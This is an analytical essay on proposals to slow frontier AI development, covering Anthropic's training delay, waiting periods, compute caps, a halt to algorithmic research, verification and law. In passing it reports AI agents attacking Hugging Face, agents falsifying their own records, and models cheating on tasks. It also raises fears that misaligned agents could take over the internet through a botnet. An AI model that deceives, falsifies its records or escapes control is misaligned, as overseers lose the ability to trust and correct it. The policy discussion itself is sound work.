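In his second essay on pacing, published on November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the passage in full in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The main purpose was to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, and Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

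The delay covers one training run. Anthropic can continue its other research, including work on training methods, and can sell its existing models. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier, so a public company can evidently announce a delay, though Amodei didn't say how much it would cost.

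Readers of StanislavKrym's post disagreed about how much Anthropic was giving up. One suspected that the company had just finished pre-training some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. RogerDearnaley pointed out that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to alignment, and that OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems in the autumn. If so, the delay may do little to weaken Anthropic's position relative to OpenAI. It is too early to know whether competitors will follow or use the six weeks to catch up.

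Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. Each time it finishes training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable.

### Amodei's case for slowing without stopping

Amodei had first called for a slowdown in September. His first reason was that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. His second was that the Hugging Face attack showed what a badly aligned group of agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

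Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have used the extra time well. He wrote that studying the alignment of models then was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and act in the world, so researchers can learn from their failures. He therefore thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. Under his proposal, companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He added that this pacing "does not mean halting model training".

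In November he proposed that American legislation rest on five principles:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organizations they license, test the models.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
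- **A speed limit.** A company must wait before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
- **Pacing the frontier.** Companies may not go beyond certain levels of ability without corresponding improvements in safety and security.

Amodei suggests an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. Anthropic's own 14-day waiting period is less than a quarter of his minimum. The wait is meant to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without people intervening or understanding the process.

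He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" partly because of the race with authoritarian states, but also because he expects great benefits from AI and believes that developers can build it safely. OpenAI stopped its top models and restarted them within two weeks, which suggests that a short, partial halt is feasible, but nobody has tried a long one.

RogerDearnaley offered a simple version of the case against stopping alone. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic leads and 60% if someone else does. Then Anthropic would lower the chance to 60% by stopping alone. If its technology might be stolen, but a thief would do no worse than an ordinary competitor, the chance still never falls below 60%, so Anthropic should continue. But if the thief is more reckless, so that theft lowers the chance to 40%, stopping is better once theft is more likely than not. Christiano's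 argument depends on something like this second case, in which a thief would be more dangerous than the competitor who would lead if Anthropic stopped.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes Amodei's insistence that federal law leave states free to go further and that complying with it not protect companies from lawsuits. He objects to Amodei's "race to the top", the idea that Anthropic's good practices lead other companies to improve theirs. To lead that race, Anthropic must also stay near the front in capabilities, which pushes its rivals to go faster, and Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

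### Why the AI Futures Project prefers to act now

Lifland answered Amodei a day later. He supports the evaluators and the testing, and thinks the waiting period is promising but too short. He mainly disagrees about how much a domestic slowdown can improve safety. He doesn't think researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help, so he wants an immediate pause and a deal with China.

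Amodei and the Project also disagree about what should determine the pace of AI development. Amodei would tie it to safety and security. One way to do that is to require a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a model won't cause harm or escape control, and to stop development if independent auditors find the argument unconvincing. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues for the Project that this rule could miss the danger that worries Christiano. A laboratory might pass every audit of its deployed models while thieves copied the methods for building much more dangerous ones. The laboratory would also slow down only when it was close to serious danger, and may learn too late that it is less able to slow down than it thought.

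Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows how to show convincingly that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would rely on contested judgments while companies pressed them for approval, so a dangerous model could receive an official endorsement. OpenAI concedes part of the problem in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, which calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues but treats full safety cases as something to aim for.

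A numerical risk limit could also sound stricter than it is. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written in August, gives the example of allowing each of three companies a 1% risk of catastrophe per month. Over 18 months, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%.

In the same document, the Project still considered well-run risk assessment the best system in principle, because a fixed restriction gains most of its time while AI is fairly weak. Extra time is most valuable late in an intelligence explosion, when the dangers are greater and AI can help more with safety research. The Project made an exception for cases where protection against theft is weak. Its reason was essentially Christiano's argument that it may then be better to use the time before there is anything dangerous to steal.

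Westover isn't certain that laboratories should pause now. They might do better to continue until their models can help secure their systems, and pause then. In September, OpenAI's agents were already finding flaws that people had missed, which weakens the argument for delaying a pause.

### How a waiting period and a compute cap work

If a laboratory finished a model on January 1 under a 90-day waiting period, its researchers would have to keep using older models to write code and run experiments until April 1. The laboratory could test and sell the new model in the meantime. Customers and the public would see the model before it helped build its successor, whereas now the order is often reversed. The waiting period would also delay any tampering by a misaligned model with the next one.

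Companies could easily evade the rule if they were allowed to have an outside firm do research with the new model and then buy the results. In August the Project suggested a wait of about nine months, and Westover has since suggested six. A waiting period restrains a laboratory most when its models are improving quickly, because an old model is then much worse than a new one. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development therefore have less reason to object to the rule.

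A compute cap limits the share of a company's computing power that may go to making models more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the example of a company that spends 64% of its computing power on capabilities research and development, 19% on serving customers and 4% on other research. After reallocation, it spends 19% on capabilities, 51% on customers and 11% on other research. The company improves its models more slowly but could earn more from the ones it already has. The cap covers training runs, experiments on algorithms and data, and any internal use of models for such work.

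The Project has also considered requiring companies to publish the safety research they do with a protected share of their chips. A company would have little reason to disguise capabilities research as safety research if its competitors also got the results. Publication could reveal methods Christiano wants to contain, though the Project would allow companies to keep some details secret, such as a model's architecture.

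*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates caps as similar to waiting periods or slightly better, and a combination of the two as best if it were politically feasible. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect later, when AI does most of the research.

### What the simulation found

The AI Futures Project estimates the effect of such rules with a computer model of AI progress. In the standard version, a developer's effective compute is the total computation it has used for training multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. Research effort, which comes from people, AI systems and computing power for experiments, improves the methods, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. The Project runs the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs and reports the middle result.

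| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait from January 2027 | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait from January 2027 | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
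| Six-week delay of one pre-training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 15% compute cap from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

Larsen and Dean made the last estimate, and Lifland made the others. For the 60–90-day wait, Lifland generously assumed that the rule would apply to every small improvement in a model. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could keep using a series of modest upgrades, and the real delay would be shorter.

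Each day of waiting delays full automation by up to about a day and the later milestone by nearly two days. This makes sense if people still do much of the research before full automation. Afterward, a laboratory depends on its models for nearly all new ideas, so having to use an old model slows each round of improvement more.

Surprisingly, Anthropic's six-week delay achieves much less than its 14-day wait would. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose, as earlier, that computing power for training grows fivefold a year and better methods contribute another tenfold, so effective compute grows fiftyfold. If a developer stops training for six weeks but keeps improving its methods, the total computing power it has spent on training is about 17% smaller when it restarts than it would have been, which puts it about 17 days behind. Over the next year that total grows fivefold, so the shortfall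 shrinks to about 3% and the developer is only about three days behind.

If the developer instead keeps training for those six weeks but stops improving its methods, it misses a 30% efficiency gain that later training doesn't make up for. It is about 25 days behind when research resumes, and still 25 days behind a year later. If methods improve more slowly, halving the computation needed every 8.4 months, then after a year the developer is about 16 days behind if it stopped research on methods and about five days behind if it stopped training.

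### What this means for Christiano's halt

On these assumptions, Christiano has chosen the more effective target, because halting algorithmic research delays a given level of ability by three to eight times as long as an equal halt in training. Stopping training can even speed up algorithmic research if the laboratory uses the idle chips for experiments.

His halt would still delay AI progress by less than its own length, because the version he described to Patel would let laboratories keep training bigger models. In the same simplified calculation, a six-month halt to algorithmic research delays a given ability by about three and a half months. Compute caps and waiting periods would let algorithmic research continue, so they can't replace his halt as protection against theft. A leading laboratory could still run a huge number of small experiments with 15% of its chips, and any good results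 could be stolen.

Chips added during a halt are a bigger problem. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* criticizes a proposed treaty that would pause software progress from about 2030 while countries kept adding chips. It cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks if the treaty collapsed in 2033, with a hundred times as many chips.

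Christiano's halt is far shorter, so the effect would be smaller. If the explosion started three and a half months late and computing power kept growing fivefold a year, the laboratory would have about 1.6 times as many chips at the start. The explosion would then be about 1.4 times as fast, so one that would have taken six months would take a little over four. The halt would therefore add three and a half months before the most dangerous period but shorten that period by about half as much. A compute cap when research resumed would prevent much of this shortening.

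The simulation also undervalues Anthropic's delay in one respect, because Anthropic wanted to improve security before it had a more valuable model to protect, and weights can't be stolen before they exist. Even if the delay slows AI progress by only three days, it could be worthwhile if it helps the company guard its next model much better. The delay protects weights but not methods. Christiano's halt, in its narrower form, stops new methods but allows larger models whose weights also need protection, so a laboratory that took theft seriously would have reason to do both.

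### How far to trust the numbers

Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the six-week delay. One likely reason is that the standard version applies each new method to all the training a developer has ever done, although the developer would have to train again to get most of the benefit. If the next big advance requires a new model trained from scratch, a delay to that run could matter for weeks. The simplified calculation has the same flaw. It also assumes that researchers don't catch up after a halt, which probably exaggerates the effect of stopping work on methods.

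The results depend heavily on the extent to which research needs chips as well as researchers, which the Project estimated partly from AI researchers' opinions. The more the need to run experiments limits progress, the better compute caps work and the less it matters which model does the researchers' coding. If ideas and labor matter more, waiting periods become more important. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Forethought calls a shortage of computing power the best objection to the idea of such an explosion, but expects it to make a big difference only in the late stages. Erdil expects it to matter much sooner.

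*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, a 2025 paper, measures AI progress by the length of task AI can complete. In its model, halving the growth of computing power would halve the growth of that length. The model concerns a lasting slowdown, so it doesn't contradict the small effect of a six-week delay. It suggests that chips and methods are hard to separate in the long run, because better methods come partly from experiments on more chips.

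The one-year estimate for the cap is at least consistent with the Project's other figures. Cutting capabilities research from 64% of a company's computing power to 15% is a 4.3-fold reduction. If a tenfold reduction makes an intelligence explosion five times slower, this one would make it about 2.8 times slower. An explosion that would have taken seven months would then take about twenty, a delay of roughly a year. But the cap would add less than four months to an explosion that would have taken two, and people would most need the extra time if the explosion were that fast.

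The Project's forecasting model had also implied that the acceleration METR found at Anthropic was very unlikely, which counts against the model because the pace of AI research is one of its inputs. Its ranking of the measures is more trustworthy than its dates. The 14-day wait should have a larger effect than the six-week delay under most reasonable assumptions, because a waiting period restricts research for as long as it lasts, while delaying a single training run doesn't. The size of the difference, whether two weeks against three days or two weeks against ten days, depends on inputs that nobody has measured well.

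## What a pause would need in order to work

The AI Futures Project can simulate waiting periods and caps on compute because each is a definite rule. Christiano's pause is still only an idea, and to turn it into a rule, someone would have to decide which research stops, who takes part, when the pause ends, how outsiders check compliance and who can enforce it.

Several groups have answered some of these questions for other kinds of pause. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a draft deal in which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who wrote it, consider this the only acceptable response to the risk of AI takeover. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American policy research group, published 23 recommendations in 2026 that would prepare the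 government to slow automated AI research if it became dangerous. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is a research agenda for an "off switch", the tools and institutions that governments would need to impose a halt. Its open questions include which chips governments would have to monitor once a halt began.

| | Scher and colleagues | IFP | Christiano's halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | Large training runs and research toward superintelligence | Automated research that crosses an agreed risk threshold | Improvements to pre-training and reinforcement learning |
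| Who takes part | Every country, if possible | Frontier companies, later other countries | Leading laboratories |
| When it ends | After alignment research has succeeded for years | When safety work makes it reasonable to go on | When weights and research secrets are secure |
| Who requires it | Governments, by treaty | Government and industry, under guidelines written in advance | The companies themselves |

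Plan A, the AI Futures Project treaty that Forethought criticized, would not pause software progress until about 2030. Scher and colleagues' proposal would restrict training and chips as soon as governments agreed. If Christiano is right that superintelligence could arrive within a year, Plan A would start too late unless something else slowed AI first. Lifland treats both deals as possible goals for talks with China after American developers have paused.

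### Which research stops

Christiano wants to stop improving methods that leak. The natural test is therefore whether a project's result would let someone train a more capable general-purpose model with the same computing power. Most work is easy to sort this way. For example, research on better rules for adjusting a model's weights would stop, while research on defenses against password theft would continue. The following three hypothetical projects are harder to sort.

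In the first, a product team finds a way to halve the computation that a model needs to answer a customer. The weights stay the same, so this looks like ordinary efficiency work. But in reinforcement learning the model also produces a huge number of attempts for the grader. If producing them takes 70% of the computation in a training run, the new method cuts the run's total computation to 65% of what it was, and the laboratory gets about 1.5 times as much training from the same chips. By the test, the project should stop, even though customers would miss out on cheaper service. The company could promise to use the method only for customers, but that promise wouldn't bind a thief.

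Suppose a safety team builds a grader that catches models cheating on programming tasks. Christiano is counting on better graders, so a ban would stop work he wants more of. But training with a more accurate grader also produces a more capable model. A reasonable compromise is to let the team develop the grader and use it to monitor existing models, but not to train new ones until the pause ends. If the grader leaked, models that others trained with it might at least cheat less.

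Finally, suppose a hospital pays a company to adapt an existing model to draft reports on scans, and the company trains it with the reinforcement learning code it already has. The model gets better at one job, but nobody learns a better way to train models, so the project can go ahead. Scher and colleagues would likewise exempt AI built for particular uses, such as self-driving cars.

The hospital project suggests a rule that is easier to apply. Under the draft agreement, medium-sized training runs could use only approved methods, and inspectors would treat an unfamiliar method as evidence of banned research. A laboratory could similarly freeze its training code on a set date. Engineers could fix bugs and security flaws but would need permission for any other change. This freeze would not cover improvements in training data, which may account for much of the progress that people credit to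 algorithms. The laboratory would also have to freeze its methods for producing and choosing data, or accept some continued progress.

Irving would let each company define its own pause, so that it can describe the pause in terms of its existing teams and projects. His version stops all frontier training runs and, optionally, small-scale capabilities research. Christiano's halt, as he described it to Patel, must stop the small-scale research but could let frontier training runs continue.

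IFP would restrict much less. It wants experts to agree beforehand on which kinds of automated research would be dangerous. A company that crossed one of those thresholds would move chips and staff to safety research, stronger defenses or products. IFP thinks models might still improve much faster than today under such a system. People who doubt AI can automate research have little reason to object, since they don't expect anyone to reach the thresholds. However, the system does nothing about methods that leak before a company crosses a threshold, which are the ones Christiano is worried about now.

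### Who has to take part

If the only aim of a pause were to keep secret methods from leaking, only companies with methods that others lack would have to stop. For those companies to keep their lead as well, the pause would also have to include anyone who could otherwise reach their current level before it ended.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind belong in the halt for both reasons. The leading American companies are so close in capability that Google would probably pass OpenAI and Anthropic if only those two stopped for six months. Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, matter mainly for the second reason, and they matter more in a twelve-month halt than in a six-month one.

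Open-weight developers publish their models, so asking them to guard their weights would achieve little. Those behind the frontier reveal few methods that the leaders lack, but they could catch up. IFP estimates from historical trends that Chinese and open-weight models lag by around eight months, twice Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. With an eight-month lag, a six-month halt would end before they caught up with the leaders' released models. With a four-month lag, they might catch up before the halt ended, although they would have less to copy while it lasted.

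Universities have too few chips to train a frontier model, but people with few chips can still find good methods, as the volunteers who developed Muon did. Including such researchers in the pause would turn a decision by a few companies into a ban on a field of research. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they want to stop. That is a small number for a treaty to cover but far too many for a voluntary six-month halt. If universities were left out, however, Chinese laboratories could use whatever academics published while the American companies had frozen their code.

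Researchers who find the halt pointless could also join a competitor that hasn't stopped and take the companies' secret methods with them. Irving's plan to move researchers to alignment and products would therefore help security as well as morale, though some would probably still leave.

A pause meant to last for years needs far more participants. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They thought a deal between only the United States and China would hold for perhaps a couple of years.

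### When it ends, and who decides

The draft agreement would end once the danger had passed. Possible conditions for ending it include several years of success in solving alignment problems and expert agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues don't want to count on AI systems to do this research quickly, because early ones may be neither good enough at it nor trustworthy. Christiano relies much more on AI to help with alignment, which is one reason his halt can be short.

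A pause that ends when security is good enough needs a definition of "good enough". RAND's levels are a starting point, but they describe attackers, and a company also needs to know exactly which defenses to install. IFP recommends that the Department of War, intelligence agencies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility. Until they do, a laboratory can't end a pause by showing that it meets an official American standard for protecting weights.

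Testing is also slow. RAND's example of an ordinary operation by a leading state agency involves a hundred people working for a year, so a full rehearsal would take as long as the longest halt Christiano has in mind. The judges would have to rely instead on a list of required defenses and some shorter attacks. For example, the company could plant a dummy file as large as its best model, along with an invented research memo, and give hired hackers an employee's password and six weeks. If the hackers got either out, the halt would continue. The memo would be much harder to protect, because it is small and many employees would need to read documents like it.

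A company shouldn't be the only judge of when its own pause ends. OpenAI decided for itself when to end its September halt, though it had a large financial interest in restarting. Its board's Safety and Security Committee is a little more independent, but Christiano sits on it and would be judging his own proposal. CAISI could assess every company, with Christiano recused from assessing OpenAI. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and the power to place staff inside frontier companies. IFP had earlier proposed a staff of 184 for CAISI.

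A halt also needs an end date. Without one, a company that can't meet the standard must either stop indefinitely or break its promise. With a limit of six months, which the judges could extend once, the company could calculate how much it stood to lose. Irving's condition, that a company resumes if no other company halts, also limits the loss. But an end date weakens the incentive to finish the security work, because a company could wait instead.

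### Counting chips and checking what they do

Checks on large training runs start with the chips, which few companies make. Under the draft agreement, governments would look for existing chips through mandatory reports, supply records, electricity use and intelligence gathering, and would track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

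The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the ban would rule out even another training run of that size. If each H100 chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about 18 days to reach the lower limit and five years to reach the upper one. The two rules therefore work together fairly well, since a small cluster can't secretly train a large model.

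But research on methods can be done far below these limits. At the same speed, a record run in the NanoGPT speedrun takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than 1/30,000 of the amount that would need approval. A researcher could run thousands of such experiments without an inspector noticing. Ideas that work only at a large scale need bigger tests, which are easier to notice.

Inspectors in a monitored data center can use power meters to help distinguish training from serving customers without revealing any secrets. They can also repeat a random sample of jobs to see whether the company described them correctly. If one job in 100 is falsely described, repeating 200 jobs gives an 87% chance of catching at least one false description, but the chance falls to 2% if only one job in 10,000 is. Repeating a job only shows whether its description is accurate, so someone who understands AI research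 still has to decide whether the experiment was allowed.

IFP also describes AI inspectors, which would examine a rival's secret code, report only whether the rival had broken the agreement, and then erase their own memory. This would help because human inspectors can leak what they see. But the July incidents are a reason to be cautious about trusting an AI to inspect other AIs. None of these technologies is mature, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on them. IFP recommends a consortium of companies and government to develop them, a pilot data center, and a contest with prizes for teams that break mock agreements without getting caught. It warns that until targeted checks exist, governments could enforce only crude limits, so "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing.

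IFP thinks the threat of legal action might be enough to enforce a halt within the United States without any new technology. But legal action requires a law or contract, and a company's public promise to stop its own research may be neither.

### Evaluators and whistleblowers

Amodei and Lifland want every frontier company to have embedded evaluators, outsiders who can read the code, sit in on meetings and ask why someone ran an experiment, which no meter can do. METR staff have already spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, and in November Mowshowitz referred to OpenAI's new "somewhat embedded evaluators".

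The amount of material to read is a serious difficulty. Claude writes over 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, and a few people can't check all of it. They would need AI to find the changes that mattered, but METR found its AI agents often unreliable when it used them to read OpenAI's transcripts. A code freeze would make the job easier, since evaluators could start with a list of changes to a limited set of files, but they would also have to look for copies of the training code elsewhere.

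Whistleblowers can reveal what evaluators miss. California's SB-53, a law on frontier AI, protects employees who report that their company is creating a catastrophic danger or breaking the law, if they reasonably believe it. An employee who reports that the company is breaking a voluntary pause might not qualify, because a small experiment on training methods is legal and doesn't look catastrophic. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would strengthen protections for people who report security weaknesses, legal violations or dangers to the public. A company could also protect anyone who reports a breach of the pause by promising in writing not to punish them.

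Whistleblowing works best when many people know about the violation. If AI agents do the experiments, one researcher could break the freeze without telling any colleagues. Agents leave records, but OpenAI's agents worked on falsifying theirs in July, so the records would need protection from the agents.

A company gains little from a secret method until it uses the method to train a model, and a large training run is much easier to inspect than a small experiment. Evaluators could compare the code for each large run with the frozen version. That would stop a company from benefiting from secret methods during the halt, but it wouldn't stop anyone from saving up ideas for afterward or leaking them in the meantime. A country that accepted such a check from another country would have to show its training code to foreign inspectors. A central question for a halt to algorithmic research is what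 means of control exist besides computing power and security, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists that question as open.

### What employees and the public have asked for

On July 28, 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

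The letter's signers wanted the ability to slow down, but did not ask for a pause. IFP notes that the letter does little to justify its three premises: that companies are close to automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that the option to slow down is a good response. IFP finds support in the data for the first premise, while the other two depend more on qualitative arguments.

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a count from the first evening that compares signatures with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn.

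| Company | Signatures | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Christiano thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. About 5.6% of their combined staff had signed this much weaker request by that evening. The figure understates support among the people who matter most, since the staff totals include non-researchers and Mowshowitz notes that senior people signed at a much higher rate. He also found SpaceX's xAI conspicuously missing from the signers, but Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) listed xAI employees among them two days later, so some may have signed in between.

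Polls suggest that the public is more willing to stop. In a survey of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute in autumn 2025, 64% said superhuman AI should be developed only after it is proven safe and controllable, or never. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, so its choice of question deserves some caution. In spring 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% of Americans would support a pause on AI research and 25% would oppose it. Both surveys predate the July incidents. Neither included a question about a halt limited to training algorithms, or about whether people would still want one if China continued, so they are better evidence of general unease than of support for Christiano's plan.

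### Voluntary agreement and competition law

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing view among AI leaders that progress may soon make a slowdown necessary, but that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. The laboratories could agree to slow down together, as Altman suggested to his staff in September, but American competition law makes this risky. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise not to improve their products is the kind of agreement prosecutors look for.

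A good motive may not be a defense under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on competitive bidding among engineers, who had argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings. The government has also treated a joint slowdown in research as a violation. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled. Unlike the carmakers' alleged delay, a pause in AI research would be meant to prevent harm, but a court would still want to know why the companies, rather than Congress, should make that choice.

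Each company can lawfully decide on its own to stop. Irving's version is closer to this than to a joint agreement, although its public invitation to rivals could look like an attempt to arrange one. Companies can ask the Justice Department beforehand whether it intends to challenge a plan. A favorable answer would help, but private parties could still sue. Cooperation on security, such as sharing information about attacks, is much easier to defend because it doesn't require anyone to stop competing. A law requiring the halt would mostly remove the antitrust problem.

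### The Accord, Congress and a treaty

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence already covers the right companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as a voluntary deal on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It had no deadlines until December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company has now agreed to do the following:

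- By December 31, form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The auditors have no deadline to finish, and none of these commitments limits research. Still, a company that wanted to freeze its training code could ask its auditor to check the freeze too, if the auditor had staff who understood the code.

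The administration seems unlikely to require a halt. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The administration may go somewhat further later, since Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington is considering giving the Accord legal force. That would make the audits compulsory but wouldn't by itself slow capabilities research.

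Bills in Congress would at least give the government more information. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and send the Commerce Department confidential assessments of the risks from models they use internally. The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June, would cover internal models that can substantially speed up AI research. These bills would fill a gap, since according to IFP, neither SB-53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack on Hugging Face.

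Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a model's release, internal use or training if the risk to the public is unacceptable, under a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary decisions. Lifland expects the decisions to be contested whatever the procedure, but would rather have the government make them than let companies weigh the risks of their own work. This power would cover large training runs, but to stop research on methods, Congress would have to define the banned research in law. That would be difficult, as the grader and the customer-service project show. A ban that covered publication would probably also face free-speech objections. Scher and colleagues point out that the United States already restricts the publication of some nuclear research.

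A treaty is the only way to bind Chinese developers. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft that borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as computing power, because more efficient training methods would keep weakening the limits on training. They estimate that efficiency triples each year, so after five years a cluster 243 times smaller could train an equally capable model.

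They concede that the political will doesn't exist and that their agreement would give up the American lead, expose some secrets to inspectors and create powers that governments could abuse. They therefore suggest building up to it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building. IFP likewise wants the United States to use its new dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them. Such talks could start soon, but a treaty could hardly be ready within Christiano's six to twelve months.

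### If two or three companies began alone

OpenAI and Anthropic, preferably with Google DeepMind, could start Christiano's halt without tracking anyone's chips or waiting for a treaty. They control their own code and can let inspectors see it. At a minimum, each would need to:

- Freeze its code for pre-training and reinforcement learning, and its methods for preparing training data, with a short written list of permitted changes.
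- Stop its AI agents from running experiments to improve those methods.
- Give a few outside evaluators access to all code changes and records of computing use, and let them publish whether it had kept to the freeze.
- State which defenses would end the halt, who would judge them, and when the halt would end regardless.
- Promise not to punish employees who report a breach.

None of this needs new technology, and some of it is already under way. The Accord's auditors are due by December 31, and Anthropic has put off its next large pre-training run until January. The companies would still have to write the security standard and get a legal opinion on how much they could say to each other. Each could announce its own halt without making it formally depend on the others, and set an early date to reconsider it.

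The list leaves out a cap on computing power, which isn't necessary to stop methods from leaking. A cap for the period after the restart would still help limit catching up, and the companies could set it before the halt began, when none of them would yet know who would benefit from breaking it.

If Google joined OpenAI and Anthropic in a pause, the main competitive risk would come from China and from the American companies just behind the three. If Google refused, OpenAI and Anthropic could still pause for a month or two to do the most urgent security work, but they would probably find it very hard to continue for six months while a competitor a few months away kept improving its methods. Google would then also have the newest methods, and the pause would do nothing to protect them from theft.
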